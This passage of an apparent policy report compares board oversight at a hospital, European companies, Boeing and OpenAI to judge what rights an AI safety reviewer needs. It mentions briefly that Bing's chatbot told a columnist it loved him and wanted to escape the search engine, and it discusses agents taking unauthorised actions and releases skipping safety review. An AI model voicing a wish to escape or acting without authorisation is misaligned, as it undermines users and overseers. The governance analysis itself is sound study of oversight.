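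In 2006 the board approved cuts of about £10 million, including some 150 jobs, at a hospital that already had too few nurses. Francis found that the board had not properly assessed how the cuts would affect patients. In the hospital evidence, this decision most resembles the bank deals and the shuttle launches, because it was a single choice made on a specific date, management strongly backed it, and people lower down could have described the danger.

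A new director of nursing then began a review of nurse numbers. The result reached the board more than a year later, in March 2008, and showed that the hospital was about 120 nurses short. Ward staff had been filing incident reports about short staffing for years. The board therefore learned of this critical shortage at least two years late, and the delay was not due to a lack of meetings.

The board had also received a statistical warning from a comparison published in 2007, which showed that many more of the trust's patients died than its mix of cases would predict. Managers suspected that clerks had recorded patients' illnesses wrongly, and put much of their effort into checking the records. This was reasonable, because poor recording can distort such figures. But it also gave everyone a reason to put off looking at the wards, just as distrust of a new calculation let Credit Suisse's staff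 discount the early Archegos breaches.

Some staff did speak up. Helene Donnelly, a nurse in the emergency department, complained in 2007 that senior nurses were telling colleagues to falsify waiting times so that the hospital would appear to meet its four-hour target. She told the inquiry that colleagues threatened her afterwards, and Francis found that the trust had not given her proper support. Falsified times would have made the hospital's performance look better to the board, and a director who read every paper in advance would only have become more confident.

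Outside bodies did little better at first. Monitor, which regulated foundation trusts, approved the trust's application in February 2008, relying heavily on the trust's own assurances. The Healthcare Commission opened its investigation the following month, largely because of the death figures and complaints from patients' families.

Like the shuttle inquiries, the Francis inquiry cannot show how often such failures happen, and other NHS boards had similar rules without failing in this way. Still, Mid Staffordshire failed even though it had regular meetings, clinicians with votes and routine papers, which is good evidence that these are not sufficient. The trustees of a Pennsylvania hospital might have heard about the problems sooner, because its safety committee must send them a count of reported events every quarter. A count of short-staffing reports would have been harder to explain away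 than a statistical estimate, provided that staff still thought the reports were worth filing.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

An AI company's board has some of the same difficulties as a hospital's. Its members cannot test a model themselves, so they depend on summaries from people who may want a launch to go ahead. Those summaries may omit problems that engineers and testers know about. If a test gives an alarming result, staff can question the test, sometimes rightly, and the release date will usually arrive before they resolve the disagreement. The Mid Staffordshire case suggests that a safety reviewer should be able to talk to the testers directly and see their raw results, as well as read the board's papers.

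The comparison is much weaker for learning from experience. Suppose a hospital admits 20,000 patients a year and 24% of them, or 4,800, suffer an adverse event. If a new safety officer cut this by a tenth, 480 fewer patients would be harmed. Chance alone would rarely change the total by more than about 170 from one year to the next, so a hospital that reviewed its records carefully could see the improvement within two years.

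Now suppose an AI developer makes four major releases a year, each with a 5% chance of causing serious harm. These invented figures give one serious harm every five years on average. A reviewer who halved the risk would achieve a far larger proportional reduction than the hospital's safety officer, but would prevent only one case every ten years on average. Over any shorter period, an excellent reviewer and a useless one could easily have identical records. Over ten years, the developer would probably also change its models, tests and safeguards many times, so results from the early releases would be weak evidence about the later ones.

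Some harms from AI are frequent enough to count. A developer can track how often users get around a safeguard, or how often an AI agent does something its user did not authorise, and a safety officer like Pennsylvania's could investigate the reports and check whether the numbers fall. Pennsylvania also makes hospitals report incidents in which nobody was hurt. Such near misses are useful in AI too, because they happen more often than disasters and may have the same causes. But it is uncertain whether fewer small failures would mean a lower risk of a catastrophic one. England's hospitals cut MRSA infections without reducing infections from ordinary strains of the same bacterium, and those two problems are much more alike than a blocked chatbot request and a catastrophe.

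Timing also matters more for a model release than for a hospital infection report. A hospital board that hears about a rise in infections one month late can still protect most of its future patients, but a developer that publishes a model's weights, the files needed to run it, cannot take them back. A rule that safety must fill 20% of the regular agenda would not address that problem, or a training run that continues without a meeting. The requirement to tell senior executives and board members about a serious event within three business days would transfer better, because the deadline depends on when the event happens rather than when the board next meets. For a release, though, the notice would have to come before the decision, when there is no harm to report yet.

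## Company boards: employee directors, observers and Boeing

A German law of 1994 gave researchers an unusually good comparison group for studying employee directors, something they lacked for hospital safety posts. The law ended employees' right to board seats at most new stock corporations but preserved it at older ones. Employee directors aren't safety reviewers, but they have guaranteed seats and receive the board's papers, and the shareholders' directors can outvote them.

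### The German reform of 1994

German stock corporations have an executive board, which runs the company, and a supervisory board. The supervisory board appoints the executives, sets their pay and can dismiss them, and it often has to approve large investments. From 1952, nearly all stock corporations had to give at least a third of their supervisory seats to representatives elected by the workforce. These representatives have the same vote and access to information as the other directors.

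In 1994 the government wanted to abolish the rule for all stock corporations with up to 500 employees. The opposition, which controlled the upper house, wanted to keep it. In late May they compromised, agreeing that corporations founded on or after 10 August 1994 would have no employee directors unless they grew past 500 employees, while older ones would keep theirs permanently.

*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020) compared corporations founded in the two years before that date with those founded in the two years after. Founders had little chance to time their registration around the cut-off, because the compromise appeared only weeks before it took effect, and registrations show no rush or delay. The law changed who sat on boards. Among listed companies with fewer than 500 employees, workers held 29.9% of the seats at those founded before 1994 and 3.0% at those founded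 later.

Slightly older companies might differ from slightly younger ones for other reasons. The study therefore also compared them with older and newer limited liability companies, whose rules did not change, in a difference-in-differences analysis like the one for the Dodd-Frank mandate.

The effect of employee directors on wages was close to zero. After allowing for differences between the workers at each company, the estimates ranged from 0.4% to 2.3%, and the more precise comparisons ruled out anything above about 4%. In the United States, by contrast, union members typically earn 10% to 20% more than other workers. Employee directors also did not narrow pay gaps within companies or increase labour's share of what the company produced.

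Jäger and colleagues found that companies with employee directors had roughly 55% to 80% more fixed assets per worker, such as buildings, machines and patents. The result surprised many economists. Michael Jensen and William Meckling had predicted in 1979 that workers with power over a company would consume its assets and scare off investors. The estimate is so imprecise that the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to a tripling. It is good evidence that employee directors did not cause investment to collapse, but weak evidence that they increased it by 55% or more.

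Supervisory boards vote on large investments but do not set wages. Employee directors could therefore discuss and vote on investment, the outcome that may have changed.

### Norway and Finland

Norwegian employees can demand one board seat at companies with at least 30 employees and up to a third of the seats at those with more than 50. Norwegian companies have a single board, so their employee directors are closer to the running of the business than German ones.

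Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues (2020), in *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?*, first followed people who changed jobs. Those who moved to a company with an employee director gained 4.3% in pay compared with former colleagues who moved to a company without one. People who moved the other way lost 3.4%. Wages also fell less in bad times at companies with employee directors. When the value of a company's output fell by 10%, wages fell by 0.2% if it had an employee director and by 0.9% if it did not.

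Blandhol and colleagues found that employee directors did not cause the benefits associated with them. The share of companies with an employee director jumps at 30 employees, but wages do not. Wages also did not change significantly in the years after a company added its first employee director. Companies with employee directors tend to be larger and more unionised, and once the study accounted for those two differences, the apparent benefits disappeared. The evidence on banks is similar. Banks that chose strong risk functions did better, but forcing others to set up a risk committee had no clear effect.

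Finland's law comes closest to an attendance right. Since 1991, workers at companies with at least 150 employees have been able to demand representation, and they negotiate its form with management. If the talks fail, they can claim a fifth of the seats on a body that the company chooses. In a 1992 survey of 300 companies, about 70% of those with worker representatives had put them on the management team. These representatives had the right to attend and speak, but almost none could vote.

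*Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) compared companies above and below 150 employees before and after the law. Output per worker rose about 7% more at the companies the law covered, with a plausible range of roughly 1% to 13%. The share of workers who lost their jobs involuntarily each year fell by about two percentage points, or 14%. Profit margins did not change, and companies did not keep their headcount below 150 to avoid the law.

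Some of this may be particular to the time, because Finland was in a deep recession. Unemployment rose from 3.5% to about 16.5%, so there were many layoffs to prevent. Harju and colleagues allowed for differences between industries, but larger and smaller companies in the same industry could still have fared differently.

The representatives said they had little power. One said in an interview that "everything comes already decided." In a 2020 survey, fewer than 5% of the 111 who replied thought they could affect strategic decisions about production, outsourcing or investment. Only a fifth of those contacted took part, so the exact figure is uncertain.

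### Why a minority seat changes so little

*Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) gives three possible reasons why employee directors have had limited effects across Europe. Shareholders can nearly always outvote them. Many European managers already consult their staff informally. Unions, labour law and cooperative habits may already solve the problems that employee directors could help with.

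The German data suggest that unions and works councils (elected bodies that represent staff in each workplace) are not the main reason employee directors had small effects. If unions and works councils had left the directors with nothing to do, the directors should have raised wages more where collective agreements and works councils were less common. They did not, and the estimated effect on wages was somewhat higher where works councils were more common. A 2015 French reform had similarly small effects, although French labour relations are much more hostile. Informal consultation is harder to rule out as an explanation.

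The lack of votes explains the wage results well, since higher wages come partly at the shareholders' expense. It does not explain the results in Finland, where productivity and job security improved even though most representatives had less formal power than German ones. Votes matter more when managers and workers want different things, but perhaps information is enough when they share a goal and know different things. For example, managers may not know that a production method wastes time, or that cutting hours would avoid layoffs, and may be glad to hear it.

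If this is right, a safety reviewer without a vote will be most useful when the decision-makers don't know about a danger and would want to avoid it, and much less useful when they know about the danger and have decided to accept it.

Employee directors are an imperfect stand-in for safety reviewers. In Germany and Norway, they have a vote and are chosen by their colleagues rather than by the executives they oversee, two advantages that a typical safety reviewer lacks. But employee directors are rarely specialists in the subject under discussion, whereas a reviewer may be the only person in the room who understands a test result.

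An employee director may also support an expansion that a safety reviewer would oppose, because her colleagues' jobs depend on the company's growth.

The studies also measured ordinary outcomes such as pay, investment and productivity. If employee directors had prevented a disastrous decision at one company in a hundred, that would be extremely valuable, but it would hardly change average wages or investment. So although the studies are strong evidence that minority seats do not shift routine bargaining, they provide almost no evidence about whether those seats prevent rare disasters.

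### What directors and observers may see and do

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law determines what information their directors can demand. Under section 220(d) of the Delaware General Corporation Law, a director may inspect the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to their role as a director. If the company refuses, it has to prove the purpose is improper.

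A director's right to information usually includes the legal advice the board receives. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears most of the state's corporate disputes, recognised three exceptions. A company can withhold advice from a director if the directors agreed to a limit in advance, if the board openly formed a special committee with its own lawyers, or if the director has clearly become the company's adversary on the matter in question.

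A single director can also force the board to meet and discuss a proposal by refusing consent, because Section 141(f) lets a board act without a meeting only if every director consents. The majority can still approve the proposal at that meeting.

But a director has no general right to see papers before a vote. In *Klaassen v. Allegro* (2014), directors had secretly planned to remove the chief executive, who was also a director, at a regular board meeting. The Delaware Supreme Court held that a board need not tell its members in advance what they will vote on at a regular meeting. Without notice of a proposal, a director will not know which records to request.

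An observer's rights come from a contract, usually one between the company and an investor. Under the model agreement of the National Venture Capital Association, an American trade group, the company must invite the observer to every board meeting and provide the same papers that directors receive. The company may withhold papers or exclude the observer to protect trade secrets or legal privilege (the confidentiality of its lawyers' advice), or to avoid a conflict of interest. OpenAI has also used the role for safety, by letting the chair of its safety committee observe the board of its for-profit company.

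| | Director | Observer under a typical contract |
|---|---|---|
| Source of rights | Delaware law and the company's bylaws | Contract |
| Attendance | All board meetings, with narrow exceptions | All board meetings, but the company may exclude the observer from part or all of one |
| Papers | Can inspect books and records, including most legal advice | Same papers as directors, minus anything the company withholds |
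| Vote | Yes | No |
| Can force a meeting by refusing written consent | Yes | No |
| Who can end the role | Usually the stockholders, not the other directors | Whoever the contract names |
| Fiduciary duty from the role | Yes | No |

The privilege exception could keep a safety reviewer who attends as an observer out of the most important part of a meeting. A board deciding whether to sell a product that might kill people will probably want its lawyers in the room, and the company could then ask the observer to leave. This is less of a problem if the reviewer is an employee, because privilege generally covers staff whose knowledge the lawyers need, but a broadly worded contract might still let the company exclude them.

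Directors have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act with care and loyalty toward the company and its stockholders. The observer role carries no such duty, although the contract usually binds observers to confidentiality, and an observer who is also a company officer has duties from that job. In *Obasi Investment v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals* (2019), a federal appeals court held that two observers did not share directors' liability for a misleading share offering, partly because they could not vote.

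This gives an observer more freedom to put public safety ahead of the share price. It also means an observer who stays silent has little to fear from a lawsuit.

### The duty to be informed: Caremark and Marchand

In the 1996 *Caremark* case, Delaware's Court of Chancery reasoned that directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure that the company has a system for reporting problems to them. Stockholders can now sue on the company's behalf if the directors either "utterly failed" to set up any such system or set one up and then consciously ignored the problems reported through it.

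Such claims are very hard to win because the stockholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty and were not merely careless. Most cases end at the first stage, when the judge decides whether the stockholders' detailed allegations, if true, would be sufficient.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was an exception. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died in 2015. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received worrying test results in the years before the deaths, but the board minutes contained no record that they told the directors.

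The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed. Blue Bell made only ice cream, so food safety was "mission critical", and the board needed its own way to monitor safety. The company argued that it had complied with food regulations and that managers discussed operations with the board. The court did not accept this as a substitute for a system that brought safety problems to the directors. Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight* notes that courts have since used the same principles against a drug company and a car parts company.

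### Boeing's first case

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing's stockholders sued the directors, and in September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Court of Chancery let the main claim proceed. In *Boeing*, Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021) place the ruling in a series of cases in which the court found that directors might be personally liable after a product safety disaster.

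The court based its ruling on the lack of safety reporting to the board. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the board did not regularly discuss it, and managers mentioned it only when they chose to. After the first crash, the directors took more than three weeks to hold a conference call about it, and attendance was optional. According to an article on JD Supra, the stockholders also alleged that the board had put rapid production and profit ahead of engineering and safety.

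These allegations never went to trial. The directors protested in *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(F)* that the judge had seen only part of the record. They agreed to settle two months after the ruling.

The settlement, which the court approved in March 2022, provided for a payment of $237.5 million to Boeing. The directors' insurers covered it, so the directors did not pay personally. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, lists the main governance terms:

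- an independent board committee, the Aerospace Safety Committee, to oversee the safety of Boeing's products
- a safety organisation inside the company that reports to the chief engineer and to that committee
- regular safety reports to the committee and the full board
- at least three directors with knowledge of aviation, engineering or product safety
- different people as chief executive and chair of the board

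Boeing had already set up the committee in 2019, after the second crash. None of the listed terms lets a safety officer stop a delivery or a production increase.

### What the reforms changed

Boeing's board became much better informed. The Aerospace Safety Committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and the full board discussed aircraft safety at every meeting. The chief aerospace safety officer reported to the board twice a year. Boeing aimed to tell the board or the committee about a significant safety incident within 24 hours or as soon as practicable. American hospitals, by comparison, have three business days to report a serious event under the federal safety measure.

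On 5 January 2024, a fuselage panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet. The plane landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts from the plug to repair some rivets and had not put the bolts back. Nobody had recorded the removal or inspected the closed plug.

The board reacted much faster than in 2018. The safety committee met within a day and twice more the following week, and some of its members then joined an inspection of the factory.

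It is less clear that better information had made the factory safer. After the blowout, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) audited Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems and identified 97 alleged breaches of its requirements. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, concluded in 2025 that the missing bolts reflected "systemic nonconformance issues." In February 2024, an expert panel that the FAA had convened on Congress's instructions reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of its workforce over safety culture. The panel had done most of its work before the accident.

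None of these reviews isolated the effect of the settlement. Boeing had lost many experienced workers during the pandemic, and Spirit was sending it defective fuselages, so quality might have been even worse without the new committee. The record shows some signs of caution. In December 2022, for example, managers warned the board about staffing, quality and suppliers, and delayed their production targets by several months. But the judge's account does not show that the directors caused the delay.

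The board papers also had gaps. In its compliance reports for 2022 and 2023, Boeing told directors that the FAA had opened investigations and taken formal action, but the stockholders could not show that directors knew what those actions were about. Some of the actions concerned Boeing's policy on removing parts, the kind of work that went wrong with the door plug. Delaware law would have entitled a director to see the FAA's letters, and one who had asked for them might have learned this.

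The board was better informed about a related problem, in which workers sometimes certified that they had finished a step correctly when they had not. Managers told directors in 2023 that this had happened at a steady rate since 2021 and that their efforts had not yet produced a meaningful improvement. The same report also described more training and better monitoring, which gave the directors a reason to wait despite the warning.

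### The second case, and what courts can add

Stockholders sued again over the door plug, arguing that the board had ignored dozens of warnings. In August 2026 Zurn, who had written the 2021 ruling, dismissed the case. She agreed with Boeing's argument that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." This time the complaint described a board that received "copious reporting" on manufacturing risks and on what managers were doing about them. Much of that reporting concerned general risks or problems unrelated to the accident.

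This approach makes sense because directors would be safer asking for fewer warnings if every warning in the board's papers could later be used as evidence of disloyalty. Zurn wanted to avoid punishing the kind of reporting that *Caremark* is meant to encourage.

The drawback is that the law barely specifies what directors should do with the information. Nelles, Traps and colleagues point out in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* that detailed records of an engaged board can help defeat a lawsuit. They represented Boeing and its directors in the case, so they have an interest in a broad reading of the ruling, but the opinion supports them on this point.

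An informed board can still be liable if it knowingly breaks the law. In 2011, the Court of Chancery found it plausible that the leaders of Massey Energy, a coal company, had deliberately violated mine safety rules to save money. Directors can also be liable for ignoring clear evidence that the company is breaking the law. But courts almost never hold directors liable for accepting too much business risk if the company broke no law.

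If a safety reviewer warns that a lawful product is dangerous, the danger would probably count as a business risk. *Caremark* gives directors a reason to make sure such warnings reach them, because a board with no reporting system could face a lawsuit after a disaster. Directors who have read the warning and discussed it in good faith can usually still approve the product without being liable to stockholders, even if the reviewer turns out to be right.

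## OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board before November 2023

In 2021 OpenAI and Microsoft, its main commercial partner, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new AI models before release. Microsoft reportedly tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on users in India without the board's approval. Later, apparently in 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a colleague that the company's lawyers had exempted a new model from review. The colleague later testified that his claim was untrue. Press reports often merge the two incidents, although the first involved Microsoft and the second a decision inside OpenAI.

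Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk. In 2024 he accused Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Microsoft and OpenAI itself of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The trial began in Oakland in April 2026, and jurors watched sworn video depositions from several former executives and directors. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers used this testimony to attack Altman's credibility, so the testimony leans toward Musk's side.

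### What the board reviewed

Microsoft (2023) described the Deployment Safety Board in a statement for the British government's AI Safety Summit. Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or "downstream deployment", which would include its use in a partner's product.

Staff prepared detailed papers on the risks they had found, how they measured those risks and what they had done about them. The papers could draw on outside evaluations and on adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave. By October 2023 the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

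The board therefore had a strong right to information about any model that reached it. In its description, Microsoft doesn't name the members, explain how they made decisions or say whether they could stop a release. According to later accounts, the board approved some changes and not others, so it probably had something close to an approval right.

Microsoft also ran its own later safety review, which examined the model inside a finished product. Reviewing the finished product is sensible because filters and limits on use can make the same model safer. But the separate review could also lead a Microsoft product team to believe that a release had passed a safety review when the joint board had never seen it.

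Helen Toner joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2021. In her deposition, she compared building AI models to alchemy and said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto's (2026) live blog for The Verge. Because there was no settled way to test a model for danger, the reviewers could receive every available document and still not know whether the model was safe.

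### The test in India

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes an excerpt from a book about OpenAI by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. According to the summary, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval, and Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors.

Microsoft was then adding a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Chambers, in Technology Record, quotes Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, as saying that the company received a new model from OpenAI in the summer of 2022. Crampton said a group of testers began probing it straight away.

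The public learned of the Indian test only after the chatbot's launch in February 2023. That month the chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine. People then noticed that users in India seemed to have encountered the chatbot months earlier (Fortune, 2023). In *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*, Al-Sibai dates the test to late 2022 and describes serious problems with it.

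Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models", and that the lessons had helped with the new Bing. That reply doesn't establish which model people in India were using two years later. Hagey reports that Microsoft's tests there included GPT-4.

Microsoft may have regarded the Indian test as preparation for a release, not a release itself. Its 2023 statement lists gradual release as one way it managed Bing's risks, because problems can surface before a product reaches everyone. A small trial is probably safer than a sudden worldwide launch, but its participants were already using the model, so a review held afterward could not protect them. The thresholds described in October 2023 appear to cover a trial inside Bing, though the companies may have worded them differently in 2022.

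OpenAI had limited influence over Bing even when it did object. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of launching a chatbot based on the unreleased GPT-4, but Microsoft launched it anyway.

### The model that nearly skipped review

In a deposition that jurors saw on 6 May 2026, Mira Murati testified that when she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, Altman told her the legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go before the Deployment Safety Board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "No", according to a Verge report reposted by TechYes (2026).

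Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", as Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) quotes her. She then made sure the model went through the board anyway, according to AI Directory.

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo gave the jury a different account, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Molo made this claim while questioning David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofits. Assuming Molo had the facts right, Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

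Molo and Murati appear to have been describing the same model. If so, Murati's account is the better evidence that a review took place, because she was directly involved and had no obvious reason to protect Altman. She testified that he had undermined her and made her job harder.

Her testimony does not prove that Altman lied, although some headlines used that word. He may have misunderstood the lawyers. The Deployment Safety Board had already reviewed GPT-4, so someone could honestly have believed that an updated version didn't need a second review. Whether he lied or made a mistake, the reviewers would not have seen the model before its release.

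The review went ahead because Murati doubted what she had heard and was senior enough to question it. A product manager told the same thing by the chief executive would probably have accepted it, and might not have felt able to check it with the general counsel.

### What OpenAI's directors knew

OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss Altman, a much stronger power than any the safety reviewers had. But Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. Daily Journal reports that company leaders had not told the board. According to Lopatto, Toner was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things." She concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company.

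The omission is easier to excuse than it looks in hindsight, because OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, few people expected it to become so popular, and directors don't normally approve every product. More seriously, according to Hagey, Altman also gave the directors wrong information about safety reviews. In the winter of 2022, he told them that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

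In that case the reviewers had examined the changes, but the directors heard the result from the executive whose plans were under review, so Toner could discover the error only from another source.

Tasha McCauley, a director from 2018 to 2023, testified that the nonprofit structure had seemed designed to resist pressure from investors. But it depended on the company's leaders keeping the directors informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", she said, according to excerpts in The Mendocino Voice. She also described resistance to oversight and "repeated crisis events" that she attributed to Altman's behaviour.

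The directors eventually gathered evidence through Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a fellow director. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Toner, McCauley and a third independent director, Adam D'Angelo, discussed their concerns with him, and one or all of them asked him to collect supporting screenshots. In the document he then wrote, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. A worried colleague's screenshots can reveal things that official reports omit, but they are a poor substitute for regular reporting because they depend on what that colleague has seen and chooses to share.

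The directors fired Altman in November 2023 but failed to persuade OpenAI's executives and employees that he should go. He returned within days, and Toner and McCauley left the board. Both therefore had reason to defend their decision when they testified, although Toner had already told some of the same story on a podcast in 2024. In an Economist article that year, Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* reports, they wrote that self-governance like OpenAI's "will not suffice". The episode shows that the power to dismiss a chief executive may be too drastic to use over a single missed review, but one company's experience can't establish that self-governance is insufficient across the industry.

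Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. She said her team, which studied the risks of highly capable AI, learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve it. OpenAI offered the team's members the chance to find other jobs there, but she saw none that would let her continue the work, and left. Losing such a team could weaken safety reviews even if every model still went through one, because fewer people would be looking for dangers to report.

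### Altman's reply and the verdict

Altman rejected Musk's main accusation. He testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it, Axios reports. OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to hurt a competitor of Musk's AI company, xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

Molo asked Altman whether he was trustworthy, and Altman answered, "I believe so." When asked whether he always told the truth, he said he was sure there had been times in his life when he had not, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). These answers concern his honesty in general and don't address Murati's account of her conversation with him.

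On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. They unanimously found that he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021 (Ars Technica, *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees*, 2026). They did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

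OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury's role was advisory, but that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day. Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS. Because the verdict depended on when Musk filed the lawsuit, it does not establish whether the testimony about Altman and safety reviews was true.

### Who decides that a review is needed

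A right to attend every Deployment Safety Board meeting and read every paper would not have helped a reviewer in either incident, because such rights take effect only once somebody has sent a model to the board. Whoever decides that a model doesn't need a review can keep the reviewers out without having to argue with them, and may also be the person who most wants the release. NASA's booster manager had a similar power before the Challenger accident, when he could waive a launch constraint he had imposed himself.

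In the illustrative figures from the start of the report, a reviewer with guaranteed attendance and information had a 21% chance of averting a danger. If a fifth of dangerous releases never reached the reviewer, that chance would fall to about 17%. For a reviewer who also had an approval right, it would fall from 46% to 37%. The drop would be larger if people mostly exempted the releases that reviewers were most likely to oppose.

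Wrongful exemptions inside a company are fairly easy to catch if somebody checks. Murati only had to ask Kwon. If the lawyers had been required to send any exemption and their reasons for it directly to the safety board, the reviewers would not have had to rely on Murati's suspicion.

A partner's release is harder to catch. OpenAI developed its models on Microsoft's computers and supplied them to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's products. Once Microsoft had a model, it could give users access without OpenAI's help, so the joint board depended on Microsoft to disclose its plans. A contract could require the partner to give notice before anyone outside either company uses a model. That requirement might be difficult to enforce, though, because OpenAI relied on Microsoft for money and computing power. Credit Suisse's staff were slow to press Archegos for similar reasons, even though Archegos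 was only a client.

In December 2023, a month after Altman's dismissal and return, OpenAI published a new safety framework that changed how findings reach the directors. According to ETV Bharat, a Safety Advisory Group would review all safety reports and send them "concurrently to Leadership and the Board of Directors". The company's leaders would still make the decisions, but the directors could reverse them. Under this framework, the directors could have seen for themselves how many of the three GPT-4 enhancements the reviewers supported. The framework would have helped less with the test in India, because the group has no report to send when nobody submits a model for review.

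## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee since 2024

OpenAI's directors set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. The committee now has an approval right, which none of the bank rules requires for a chief risk officer. Its chair may observe every meeting of the company's board, and has testified that the committee used its powers to delay releases. But in the summer of 2026 a serious failure arose from OpenAI's internal tests, where the committee's rights are least clear.

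### From an advisory group to an independent committee

The board announced the committee on 28 May 2024, two weeks after the resignations of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI. Four directors led the committee, namely Bret Taylor (the board's chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman (OpenAI's chief executive). Its job was to make recommendations to the full board, so Altman was helping both to review his own company's safety and to decide how to respond to the findings.

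The committee spent its first 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety processes. In September 2024 the board accepted the committee's recommendations and made the committee independent of management, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, Altman and Taylor left, and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined.

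The new committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until OpenAI addressed safety concerns. It had already reviewed the safety tests of the o1 model, which OpenAI launched that month.

The committee, though, would rely mainly on the company's leaders for information. Altman had misinformed the directors when briefing them in 2022, overstating how many GPT-4 changes the reviewers had approved. OpenAI also promised the committee "regular engagement" with members of the safety and security teams, which at least gave it a chance to hear a different account.

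OpenAI's own board had decided all of this and could have reversed it. A year later, when OpenAI needed something from two state governments, it made the arrangement much harder to undo.

### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that can make money for investors but must pursue a stated public purpose. The nonprofit that controls it is now called the OpenAI Foundation. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state, and Delaware's represents the people a Delaware nonprofit is supposed to benefit. Both reviewed the plan and agreed not to object in return for a set of commitments.

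The California Attorney General (2025) reached an agreement with OpenAI on 27 October 2025. Six of its 28 numbered paragraphs matter most for the committee.

Paragraph 8 requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security issues, and not investors' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Paragraph 8 is much stricter than *Caremark*, which usually leaves directors free to accept a lawful business risk once they have discussed it. But a director who sincerely believes that an early release would benefit humanity could still vote for it, even if it is risky. Paragraph 8 also doesn't apply to the managers who decide from day to day which tests to run.

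Under paragraph 9, the committee belongs to the Foundation, and a contract between the Foundation and the company must give it "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security. Paragraph 11 confirms that the committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Otherwise, a company that writes its own thresholds could use them to overrule the reviewer.

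The committee's power to stop a scaling decision is less certain. Paragraph 9 describes its remit as "model development and deployment", which suggests that it includes training and internal use, but paragraph 11 mentions only halting releases. The contract and a board resolution of 15 September 2024 that defines the committee's authority probably settle the question, but OpenAI has published neither.

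Paragraph 10 contains the attendance and information rights. The committee's chair must be a director of the Foundation but not of the company. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees. He must also receive the information the company regularly shares with its board, and any other information on AI safety and security that it shares with the board.

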